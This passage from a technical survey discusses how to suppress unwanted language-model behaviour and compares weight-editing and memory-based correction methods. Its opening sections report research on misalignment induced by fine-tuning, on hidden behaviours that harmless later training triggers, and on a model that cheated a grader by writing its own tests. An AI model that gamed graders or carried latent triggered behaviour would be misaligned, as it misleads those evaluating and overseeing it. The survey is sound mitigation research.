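Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late in training. By stopping at the last point before it became statistically detectable, they kept 93% of the programming task's training effect on average. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about early stopping, because the model they examined was still improving at the task after misalignment began to rise. The two results are compatible, since a model can learn most of a task early and still gain a little later. But misalignment too slight to detect may still be present, so early stopping reduces the risk but may not remove it.

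Another remedy is to add good examples to the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a prompt asked for the answers in a form that resembled code.

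Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, and 0.41% of its answers with the code-like prompt were misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Testers who asked only the usual questions would have missed most of the remaining misalignment in both experiments.

### Behaviours that training links together

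Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately linked unrelated behaviours in models. They first trained models on 1,000 documents about an invented character, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Training on the documents alone did not make the models do either. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the duck-like science explanations. The models learned the style and also began to encourage users to let their friendships fade.

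Across three characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of relevant replies. It never appeared in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. Training on a similar behaviour, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, produced it in at most 10% of replies. A developer could therefore test a model, find nothing wrong and later trigger the hidden behaviour with harmless training.

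The links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After being fine-tuned on the duck-like style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of relevant replies. No document mentioned both the style and the whisky, so searching the training data would not turn up a single document that explained the result.

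Suppression worked well when the researchers knew what to suppress. Before the final fine-tuning, they trained the model on 1,000 examples of the second behaviour using negative preference optimisation, which makes the example replies less likely than they were in the original model. The final fine-tuning still taught the intended behaviour, but the second behaviour appeared in 0% of replies for all three characters.

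This is some of the best evidence here for a targeted correction, because it stopped one behaviour without preventing the model from learning the behaviour linked to it. However, someone has to discover the link first. Minsky's censors have the same limit, since they learn from bad results that have already occurred. The documents also stated the links very clearly, and it is uncertain how often ordinary training data creates links this strong.

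### Confining the change

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to limit spread to other prompts without knowing which ones it would affect. While training a model with one prompt, they also penalised differences between its word probabilities and the original model's in replies given without a special prompt. In the goblin experiment with the "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty reduced mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%.

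They also used it in reinforcement learning on programming problems where a flaw in the grading let the model earn full marks by writing its own test. The table shows results with the training prompt, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Correct solutions | Replies that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| With a standard penalty on change | 40.7% | 0.0% |
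| With the penalty on unprompted replies | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Both penalties stopped nearly all the cheating, but the one on unprompted replies kept much more of the improvement in programming. Nobody had to identify the cheat in advance, because this penalty discourages any reply that the original model would rarely have given. It therefore helps only if the original model behaves well. The original model in this experiment had never cheated, but if a model already mentioned goblins too often, the penalty would tend to preserve that habit.

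## Editing the weights behind one output

Most work on model editing follows an approach called locate-then-edit. Researchers look for the part of the network that contributes most to an output, then change its weights with a formula instead of training the model further.

### Finding the layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on which most later methods build. To locate a fact, they ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

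1. In a normal run, they recorded all the activations while the model predicted "Seattle".
2. They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one activation vector to its value from the normal run. If "Seattle" regained much of its probability, that vector was important.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward part recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name. Researchers dispute whether these layers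 "store" facts, but editing requires only that changing the layer changes the answer.

### The formula

In a feed-forward block, the second weight matrix *W* turns a key *k* into a value *Wk*. Here the key is the whole vector of activations that reaches *W*, whereas Geva and colleagues treated each neuron's weights as a separate key.

ROME needs a key *k*\* that represents the subject and a value *v*\* that leads to the new answer. Meng and colleagues got *k*\* by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and averaging the keys. With the weights fixed, they used gradient descent to search for *v*\*, a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" close to the original ones.

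The new matrix *W'* has to turn *k*\* into *v*\*. Many matrices would do this, and ROME uses the one that disturbs ordinary keys least, as measured by the sum of $|W'k_i-Wk_i|^2$ over a large sample of keys $k_i$ from Wikipedia text. If *C* is the sum of the products $k_ik_i^T$, the answer is

$$W'=W+L\,(C^{-1}k^*)^T,\qquad L=\frac{v^*-Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^Tk^*}$$

To see why, let *D* be the change *W'* − *W*. The total disturbance is then the trace of $DCD^T$, and *D* must satisfy $Dk^*=v^*-Wk^*$. Minimising the disturbance under this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier gives $DC=L\,k^{*T}$ for some vector *L*. Multiplying both sides on the right by $C^{-1}$ gives $D=L\,k^{*T}C^{-1}$, and the constraint determines *L*.

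The factor $C^{-1}$ makes the edit respond less to directions in which ordinary keys tend to be large. For example, if $k^*$ is (1, 1) and $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, then $C^{-1}k^*$ is (1/9, 1), so the edit responds nine times as strongly to the second component, where ordinary keys tend to be smaller.

### A worked edit

Suppose *W* and *C* are both the 2-by-2 identity matrix, so that every key starts out as its own value. The edit should make the key (1, 0) return (0, 1). The gap $v^*-Wk^*$ is (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so

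$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key and still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps the edited one, used to return (0.6, 0.8) and now returns (0, 1.4).

In general, the edit changes the value for any key *k* by

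$$\frac{k^{*T}C^{-1}k}{k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*}\,(v^*-Wk^*)$$

The fraction measures the overlap between the two keys. It is 0.6 for the key (0.6, 0.8), so this key receives 60% of the change. The edit affects every key whose overlap is not exactly zero, whereas a censor acts only inside its circle.

The key also represents the subject, not the question. If an engineer changed Jane Roe's telephone number this way, the model would use the new value whenever her name appeared, including in questions about her job. The penalty on "[subject] is a" is meant to limit this effect.

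### Results for single edits

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they wrote for the test. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and the same criterion applies to reworded prompts. For nearby subjects whose correct answer is the old one, the old answer should stay more probable. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL over 7,500 cases.

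| Method | New answer wins | New answer wins when reworded | Old answer wins for nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

In one example, the goal was to make the model give medicine as the field of the physicist Pierre Curie. Editing with ROME did not change the field the model gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan, but two competing methods changed his field to medicine as well.

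ROME has two limits that matter for suppression. It edits a fact in one direction only, so an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and it needs a new answer to replace the old one. The test for success is also lenient, because an edit passes even if the old answer is only slightly less probable than the new one and can still come up often.

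### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME makes one edit at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which makes thousands of edits in one calculation and spreads them over several layers. It relaxes the requirement that each new answer be exact. If $K_n$ contains the new keys and $V_n$ their intended values, MEMIT looks for the change *D* that minimises

$$\|(W+D)K_n-V_n\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|Dk_i|^2$$

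The first term measures how far the edits fall short, and the second measures the disturbance to ordinary keys. The number λ sets the balance between them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that a λ close to zero gives ROME's exact edits, while a very large λ prevents any disturbance to the sampled keys.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) takes this second approach. It multiplies each change by a projection matrix that removes every component along the protected keys, so those keys return the same values however large the edit is. It also penalises interference with earlier edits.

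The table shows the results of applying the three approaches to the worked example. The MEMIT column uses λ = 1. The last column uses projection to protect the key (0.6, 0.8) and omits AlphaEdit's additional penalties.

| Key | Original value | ROME | MEMIT | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
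| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

MEMIT halves the side effect by making only half of the edit. Projection makes the whole edit and protects the chosen key, but it disturbs (0, 1), which ROME did not affect. If the owner protected both keys, no direction would be left for the edit. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room, but AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the keys in its sample. The guarantee is also approximate, because the method treats directions that the sample hardly uses as if the sample never used them.

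Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original tests with 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. On CounterFact, the edited model ranked the new answer above the old one in 99.25% of cases and in 93.40% of reworded ones, close to the original results. But the score for nearby subjects fell from 89.48% to 68.96%. The corresponding score on another test, ZsRE, did not fall. The CounterFact result is more informative because the ZsRE score is based on randomly chosen facts, whose keys probably overlap little with those of the edited facts.

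AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the models' designs break assumptions in the formula. Gemma 2, for instance, rescales the output of each feed-forward layer, so a change to the weights no longer has a proportional effect.

### Edits that accumulate

Companies find errors over time, so they would need to edit a model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that scores for nearby facts declined steadily with each successive edit by the editing methods ROME and MEMIT. A single further edit could then disable a model edited with ROME, while models edited with MEMIT declined gradually for much longer.

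The worked example shows how this can start. After the ROME edit, suppose the owner notices that (0.6, 0.8) has gone wrong and uses a second ROME edit to restore it. The matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.64&0.52\end{pmatrix}$$

The key (0.6, 0.8) gives the correct output again, but (1, 0) now returns (0.36, 0.64), so the repair has undone more than a third of the first edit. It has also changed the output for (0, 1), which had been correct until then. If the owner had calculated both edits together, both would have been exact, but the output for (0, 1) would still have changed.

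Liu and colleagues compared making edits one at a time with making them all in one batch on Llama 3 8B. When edits were made one at a time, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000, and the model lost the new answers and its general language ability. The model still worked after 10,000 edits made in one batch.

They attribute the difference to growth in the size of the weights. If each edit ignores earlier ones, the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit protects the keys of earlier ones, as in AlphaEdit, growth is at most logarithmic. With a batch calculation, growth stays below a fixed limit. These are worst-case bounds, but the three approaches ranked in the same order when weight growth was measured.

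A batch calculation doesn't require all the edits to arrive together. Liu and colleagues keep two running totals:

$$A=\lambda C+\sum_i k_ik_i^T,\qquad B=\sum_i r_ik_i^T$$

Here $r_i$ is the gap between the intended value for edit *i* and the value the original weights gave. Each new edit adds one term to each total, and the correct overall change is $BA^{-1}$. In a single layer, this gives exactly the same weights as applying all the edits in one batch. The match may be inexact when edits to one layer alter the keys that reach the next.

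After 10,000 edits with this method, Qwen3-8B still gave 91.3% of the new answers and scored 70.5% on a general knowledge test, down only slightly from 72.5% after 1,000 edits. Locality was much worse. On CounterFact, after 1,000 edits, the model kept its original output for only 11.3% of the prompts whose outputs should not have changed, and after 10,000 edits this fell to 8.8%. The method therefore prevents collapse but still does a lot of damage to the model's outputs on prompts close to the edits.

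### Why general abilities collapse

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the part of a weight matrix that edits damage. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^T$$

Each piece responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and writes to one output direction, $u_i$, with a strength $\sigma_i$ called a singular value. In Llama 3 8B, keeping only the strongest pieces, which made up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 62.6% of the model's performance on a set of language tests. Random changes to the inputs of the strongest pieces sharply reduced performance, while changes of the same size to those of the weakest had little effect.

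Zhang and colleagues then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. Performance fell rapidly after round 10. By round 20, the model had lost nearly all its ability on the tests, and its strongest directions were nearly perpendicular to the original ones.

Their remedy, REVIVE, rewrites each edit in terms of the original directions and deletes every component that reads from or writes to a strong direction. With edits in batches of 100, MEMIT reduced Llama 3 to near-zero performance after 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit did so after 8,000. The versions with REVIVE kept an average of 86.34% of their performance after 10,000 edits. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both lasted longer here than in Liu and colleagues' test, probably because that test made one edit at a time.

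REVIVE's success supports the idea that damage to the strong directions causes the collapse. But REVIVE also keeps the weights from growing, so growth could be part of the cause. In one layer of another model, GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised a measure of weight size from 106 to 20,947, but only to 163 when REVIVE filtered the edits. Even with REVIVE, MEMIT edits lowered Llama 3's score on nearby facts from 89.73% to 62.17%.

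Collapse can also affect safety. Suresh and Hariharan extended their AlphaEdit runs to 10,000 edits, none of them related to refusals, and tested the models on XSTest, the benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. Llama 3 8B's score held until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply.

### Preserving the other answers

Fine-tuning can also make these edits, and a change to the training objective can reduce its side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the new answer's probability towards 1 and does not control how the probabilities of the alternatives change. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) stops raising it at a set value, normally 0.85, and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other words.

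Suppose a model gives "Seattle" 60%, "Portland" 30% and "Tacoma" 10%, and an edit raises "Paris" from almost nothing to 85%. If the other words keep their proportions, they fall to 9%, 4.5% and 1.5%. Another penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions at earlier points in the prompt.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 3,000 CounterFact edits. "General ability" is an average over five tests, including mathematics and translation.

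| Method | New answer given | Given when reworded | Outputs preserved elsewhere | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.87% | 1.18% | 100% | 62.11 |
| ROME | 15.42% | 3.73% | 1.00% | 17.52 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.33% | 59.40% | 15.80% | 25.46 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.77% | 55.83% | 1.87% | 41.92 |
| KLOD | 99.70% | 47.37% | 44.75% | 60.77 |

AlphaEdit's 15.80% in Jeong and colleagues' test looks much worse than the 68.96% that Suresh and Hariharan found, mainly because the measures differ. Jeong and colleagues check whether the model still predicts the same words, while Suresh and Hariharan check only whether the old answer is still more probable than the new one.

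KLOD's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is convincing because both were trained on the same edits in the same way. When Jeong and colleagues removed the penalty on other words, preservation fell from 44.75% to 9.15%. The comparison with ROME and AlphaEdit is less fair because KLOD trained on all 3,000 edits together over several passes. Scope also trades off against locality. Raising the target probability from 0.85 to almost 1 increased success on reworded prompts to 62.35% but cut preservation to 19.48%.

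### Surface compliance

An edited model can give the new answer to a direct question but still favour the old one in another format. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this surface compliance in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B, then tested each one by having the model write its own answer and by having it choose from options that included both the old and new answers.

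| Editor | Wrote the new answer | Chose the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit, two methods designed for long series of edits, barely changed which option the model chose. AlphaEdit did change the choice, but it also disturbed unrelated outputs the most.

Even AlphaEdit's edits were fragile. When the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, the edited model chose the new one in only 5.9% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the original model. When Gu and colleagues replaced the 1,000 new answers with different ones and then edited the first set back in, the AlphaEdit model chose that first set 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4%. An engineer who may need to reverse an edit should therefore keep a copy of the original weights.

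Gu and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure to change the model's internal beliefs. A simpler reading is that the edit's effect depends on the form of the question. Either way, the gap is a form of under-suppression, because someone looking for Jane Roe's number could give the edited model several candidates and see which one it picked, even if the model never wrote the number unprompted.

### Suppressing memorised text

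Replacing a fact requires a new answer, but often the aim is only to stop an output. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for stopping a model from reciting memorized text. Output Vector Editing (OVE) changes the output vector of a feed-forward neuron (its "value" in Geva and colleagues' terms) so that the neuron stops promoting one chosen token, while altering its effect on other tokens as little as possible. Switching the neuron off would remove everything it contributes.

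How well this works depends on the token. The calculation achieves only a fraction *c* of the change it asks for, because many tokens share the same directions. At the strength Hakimi and colleagues used, a neuron's direct support for the token is multiplied by

$$1-21c$$

With *c* = 0.2, the neuron's strong support turns into opposition more than three times as large, while with *c* = 0.02 the neuron keeps 58% of its original support. The method therefore searches the passage for the tokens where an edit of a given size should have the most effect.

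Hakimi and colleagues tested the method on 634 passages of 20 tokens that the model OLMo-7B reproduced when given the preceding text. They counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 attempts, using several ways of picking tokens, came close to the original. REVS, an earlier method that moves tokens down the model's ranking, used about 376 updates per passage.

| Measure | OVE, up to 5 updates | OVE, up to 20 updates | REVS |
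|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable when always picking the likeliest token | 14.51% | 1.10% | 12.62% |
| Recoverable in any of 21 attempts | 24.45% | 2.05% | 32.02% |
| Damage to other uses of the same tokens | 19.31% | 53.34% | 4.06% |
| Rise in perplexity after 100 accumulated edits | 52.88 | 255.17 | 2.10 |

REVS looked slightly better than the five-update version of OVE until the test included more ways of picking tokens. This is a good reason to distrust any claim of suppression based on one attempt per prompt.

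The damage is easy to miss on general tests. With up to five updates, an edit changed scores on those tests by less than 0.4 percentage points but spoiled the model's output in about a fifth of the other contexts that needed the same tokens. To stop a model reciting Jane Roe's number, such an edit would have to make some of the number's digits less likely, and thousands of other numbers contain those digits too.

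The effect of accumulated edits was also unpredictable. With the five-update version, perplexity rose from 16.59 by only 1.30 after 50 edits. After 100 edits, the rise ranged from 1.51 to 107.65, depending on the order of the edits. OVE's advantage in suppression did not carry over to the three other models that Hakimi and colleagues tried, where REVS left fewer passages recoverable.

### Editing as unlearning

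*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) used ROME to make Llama 2 7B forget a tenth of the invented authors in TOFU. Hossain and Kagal made one edit for each of about 400 questions, changing the answer to "dummy". They compared the edited model with one that had never trained on those authors.

A statistical test could not distinguish the edited model's pattern of answers about the forgotten authors from the comparison model's (*p* = 0.121, with failure set at below 0.05). None of the four standard unlearning methods in the study passed this test. But the edited model scored only 0.153 for utility on everything else, against 0.614 for the comparison model. Its answers about the authors it was supposed to retain had almost nothing in common with the correct ones.

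When Hossain and Kagal instead used plausible wrong answers or polite evasions as replacements, ROME damaged the model even more, so that it produced no output for many questions. Adding examples of wrong answers to the prompt, without changing the weights, also passed the forgetting test and kept utility at 0.473.

These results come from a harsh test of ROME, which Meng and colleagues designed to study single facts. They also show a weakness in the measure of forgetting, since a model can pass it after losing most of its abilities.

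### How far the damage supports Minsky

For a single edit, the evidence supports only a mild version of Minsky's premise that changing a general mechanism to fix one bad case makes it less useful. ROME lowered the score for nearby subjects by 2.7 points, which could be acceptable if the edit removes a dangerous output. The harm also increases with the overlap between keys, so an edit may do almost no harm if its subject is isolated and much more if the subject has many close neighbours.

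The premise is much stronger for a long series of edits, which is how Minsky expected people to correct themselves. A weight edit resembles one of his additive repairs in that it adds a matrix to the old one without removing it. Unlike a pointer from one frame to another, though, the added matrix changes the output for every input that overlaps with the edited key.

The batch method and REVIVE show that part of the collapse comes from calculating the weight changes poorly, not from changing the weights at all. Better calculation has so far protected general ability more than it has protected nearby facts. The longest test of KLOD made 150,000 edits on ZsRE, far fewer than the millions of prohibitions Minsky imagined. The model still gave about 90% of the new answers but preserved only about 60% of its outputs on unrelated questions.

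## Keeping corrections in a separate memory

A weight edit affects every input whose key overlaps with the edited one, and a long series of such edits can make a model collapse. Engineers can instead leave the weights alone and store each correction in a separate memory, with a test for when it applies. The original model handles inputs that fail the test. This design is the closest modern counterpart of Minsky's censor, although it usually supplies a new answer as well as stopping the old one.

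### SERAC

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which stores corrections as plain text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". For each new input, a scope classifier estimates the probability that each correction applies. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a small second model generates the output from the input and the correction with that probability. Otherwise, the original model generates the output.

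Suppose the list holds one correction about the prime minister and another about a submarine. If the classifier gives "Is Theresa May the UK PM?" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02, the second model answers using the correction about the prime minister. A question about the French president might score 0.3 and 0.01, so it would go to the original model. A correction can also describe behaviour. After Mitchell and colleagues added "Topic: vaccines Sentiment: positive", a chatbot that had called vaccines dangerous spoke positively about vaccines.

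A harder test of SERAC included questions whose answers follow from a correction and others that only resemble it. With ten corrections in the list, SERAC correctly answered 91.3% of the questions within the corrections' scope and changed 2.8% of the outputs outside it. A simpler system, which returned a stored answer whenever the model's activations were close enough to stored ones, answered 51.5% correctly and changed 13.2%.

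SERAC's main difficulty was deciding when a correction applied. On the harder questions in scope, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the second model 98.7%. In a fact-checking test, the classifier correctly left alone only 70.6% of the closely related claims that were out of scope. Some claims differ only in a number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths. A classifier that read the claim and the correction together, instead of comparing a summary vector of each, reduced wrongly changed outputs from 24.7% to 7.4%, but needed more computation.

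### GRACE

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, put the memory inside the model, at one layer. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation vector that reached the layer when the model made the mistake. The value is a replacement for the layer's output, which gradient descent adjusts until the later layers produce the right answer. If *h* is the vector for a new input and $k_i$ is the nearest key, the layer's output is

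$$\begin{cases}v_i & \text{if } |h-k_i|<\varepsilon_i\\ f(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $v_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ are that key's value and radius, and *f* is the original layer. This is almost exactly the censor from the small matching program, with a circle around a known bad case. It acts early, before the model has produced any of its reply.

The system adjusts the radii as corrections arrive. The table shows how, using positions on a line instead of vectors with thousands of components. Every new key starts with a radius of 1.

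| New correction | What the system does | Keys afterwards (radius) |
|---|---|---|
| Position 0, answer P | Adds a key, because the memory is empty | 0 (1) |
| Position 5, answer Q | Adds a key, because no other is near | 0 (1), 5 (1) |
| Position 1.5, answer P | Expands the nearby key, which has the same answer | 0 (2), 5 (1) |
| Position 1.2, answer R | Splits the space, because the nearby key has a different answer | 0 (0.6), 1.2 (0.6), 5 (1) |

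In a split, both keys get a radius of half the distance between them. Expanding a radius saves memory, but it leaves no key at the position of the new correction, so a later correction can undo that one. After the split in the last row, position 1.5 is only 0.3 from the key at 1.2, so it now gets R instead of P.

The radii seem to catch unrelated questions fairly rarely. After 1,000 corrections to a small question-answering model, GRACE scored 0.96 out of 1 on the corrected questions, using only 137 keys. Its score on the model's original test fell from 0.72 to 0.69, so the radii did catch a few unrelated questions. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.82 on the corrected questions and 0.56 on the original test. GRACE saves keys when many corrections have the same answer. When Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected 1,392 sentences in biographies, nearly every correction needed its own key.

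### WISE

A starting radius large enough to catch rewordings also catches more unrelated inputs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, found that GRACE handled rewordings poorly, while methods that changed the weights disturbed other outputs. Their system copies one of the model's weight matrices, *W*, and trains only the copy, *W'*, on the corrections. For an input with activations *a*, a router calculates

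$$\|(W'-W)a\|$$

which measures how much the copy would change the layer's output. If the result is above a threshold, the model uses the copy.

In the weight edit from the previous section, this score is 1.41 for the edited key (1, 0), 0.85 for (0.6, 0.8) and 0 for (0, 1). With a threshold of 1, the router would use the copy only for the edited key, so the key (0.6, 0.8), which received 60% of the change under ROME, would keep its original value.

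Training raises the scores of corrected inputs and lowers those of unrelated inputs. The threshold is the lowest score among the corrected inputs, so one low-scoring correction makes the whole memory apply to more inputs. The corrections also share the copy's weights and can overwrite one another. To limit this, WISE trains groups of corrections on different random subsets of the weights and then merges the results. On Llama 2 7B, its score on corrected questions still fell from 0.98 after one correction to 0.77 after 1,000. Its score on reworded questions was only slightly lower, at 0.72, which suggests that overwriting was a bigger problem than recognising the rewordings.

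### MEMOIR

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) reduced this overwriting by giving each correction its own set of columns in an added matrix. In Llama 3 8B, the matrix has 14,336 columns and each correction changes 4,096 of them. To choose the columns, the system finds the 4,096 largest activations for the input and applies a fixed shuffle to their positions, which spreads the corrections across the matrix. Similar inputs tend to have similar large activations, so the system can also use the set of columns to recognize inputs that resemble a corrected one.

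When a new input arrives, the system compares its fingerprint with the stored ones. If the best match shares at least 40% of its columns, compared with about 29% for two random sets of this size, the system switches on that correction's columns. Otherwise, it switches off the whole added matrix. Without this matching step, the score for leaving unrelated questions alone fell from 1.00 to 0.68.

The table shows results from the same study for Llama 3 8B on ZsRE, the question-answering test. Each cell gives the scores for answering the corrected questions, answering rewordings of them, and keeping outputs on unrelated questions unchanged.

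| Method | 1,000 corrections | 15,000 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit (changes the weights) | 0.84 / 0.77 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.00 |
| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.28 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.66 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.41 / 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.94 / 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.98 |

All three separate memories preserved the answers to unrelated questions, even after 15,000 corrections. But this was an easy test of locality. In one example, the correction is about which network broadcast a German science programme, and the unrelated question is about when an English version of a Japanese cartoon comes out.

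### HoReN

HoReN (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) keeps GRACE's separate keys and values but changes how it matches them. It first scales every vector to length one, so that only direction counts. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 units apart but become identical after scaling because they point the same way. Fang and colleagues argue that direction carries the meaning of a request, while length depends more on its wording.

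HoReN then moves the new vector slightly towards the stored keys, using a step from Hopfield networks, a type of memory that recovers a stored pattern from an imperfect version of it. If *q* is the new vector and the rows of *K* are the keys, the step is

$$p=\text{softmax}(20\,qK^T),\qquad q'=\text{normalise}\bigl(0.9\,q+0.1\,\text{normalise}(pK)\bigr)$$

where "normalise" means scaling to length one. A correction applies if the cosine of the angle between *q'* and the best key is above a threshold, which is 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B.

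Suppose two keys are at right angles and a reworded question lies 33° from the first key. The cosine is 0.839, just too low for the correction to apply. The softmax gives the first key over 99% of the weight, and the step raises the cosine to 0.867, which is high enough. A vector halfway between the keys doesn't move. Fang and colleagues take only one small step because repeating it would eventually pull unrelated inputs towards stored keys.

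With 1,000 corrections to Llama 3.1 8B, scaling raised the score on rewordings from 0.07 to 0.33, and the Hopfield step raised it to 0.93, with almost no loss elsewhere. Some of the gain from the Hopfield step may come from wider matching. In the two-key example, the step has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.82, and the Llama comparison kept the threshold fixed.

HoReN also handles new corrections differently from GRACE. If a correction matches an old key with the same answer, HoReN trains that key's value further. If the answers conflict, it adds a new key without shrinking anything, then uses whichever key is closer to the input.

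After 50,000 corrections from ZsRE and similar data, HoReN still scored about 0.89 or higher on all three measures. It did less well on WikiBigEdit, where the questions whose answers should stay unchanged share subjects with the corrections. After 1,000 corrections there, it scored 0.99 on corrected questions and 0.75 on rewordings, but only 0.65 on keeping other answers unchanged. AlphaEdit, which edits the model's weights, scored 0.19 on that last measure.

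Scores also depend on how researchers set up each method. Fang and colleagues measured 0.02 for GRACE on rewordings with Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.37 in the MEMOIR study, probably because they used one starting radius, while the MEMOIR figure is the best result from three.

### What a separate memory offers

The best argument for these methods is their guarantee that the model's output stays exactly the same when no correction matches the input, however many corrections the memory holds. A matching error can spoil an answer, but only where a correction is applied. None of the weight edits in the previous section guarantees unchanged outputs for inputs outside its protected sample.

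Corrections are also easier to reverse. An engineer can delete an entry from SERAC's list without affecting the others. With GRACE, the engineer may also have to restore a radius that shrank in a split. WISE merges its corrections into one matrix, so removing a single one is much harder. In MEMOIR, deleting a fingerprint stops the system from retrieving that correction, but the correction's changes to the added matrix remain.

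Finally, people can inspect the memory. Anyone can read SERAC's list of corrections. GRACE's keys are lists of numbers, but an engineer can run test questions through the model and record which key each question activates. Editing the weights leaves no such record unless someone keeps one separately.

### Recognising the case is another best-match problem

SERAC, GRACE, MEMOIR and HoReN compare a new input with stored cases and act on the closest one. WISE doesn't look up stored cases, but its router still has to distinguish inputs covered by a correction from the rest. All five systems therefore move the matching problem from the model to the memory, where matching too narrowly causes under-suppression and matching too broadly causes over-suppression.

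*When to Write and When to Suppress* (Zhang and Huang, 2026) compares several matching rules on questions that a correction should leave alone. The table shows how often two of the rules left those questions alone.

| Rule for applying a correction | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| The request contains the subject's name | 98% | 0% |
| The request has a similar meaning | 49% | 90% |

Matching by name worked well in their CounterFact test, where these questions were about other subjects but had similar meanings. It failed every time in their version of ZsRE, where the questions were often about the same subject but asked something else. If the correction is for Jane Roe's telephone number, a rule based on her name would also apply to questions about her job, while one based on meaning might apply to requests for a hospital's number.

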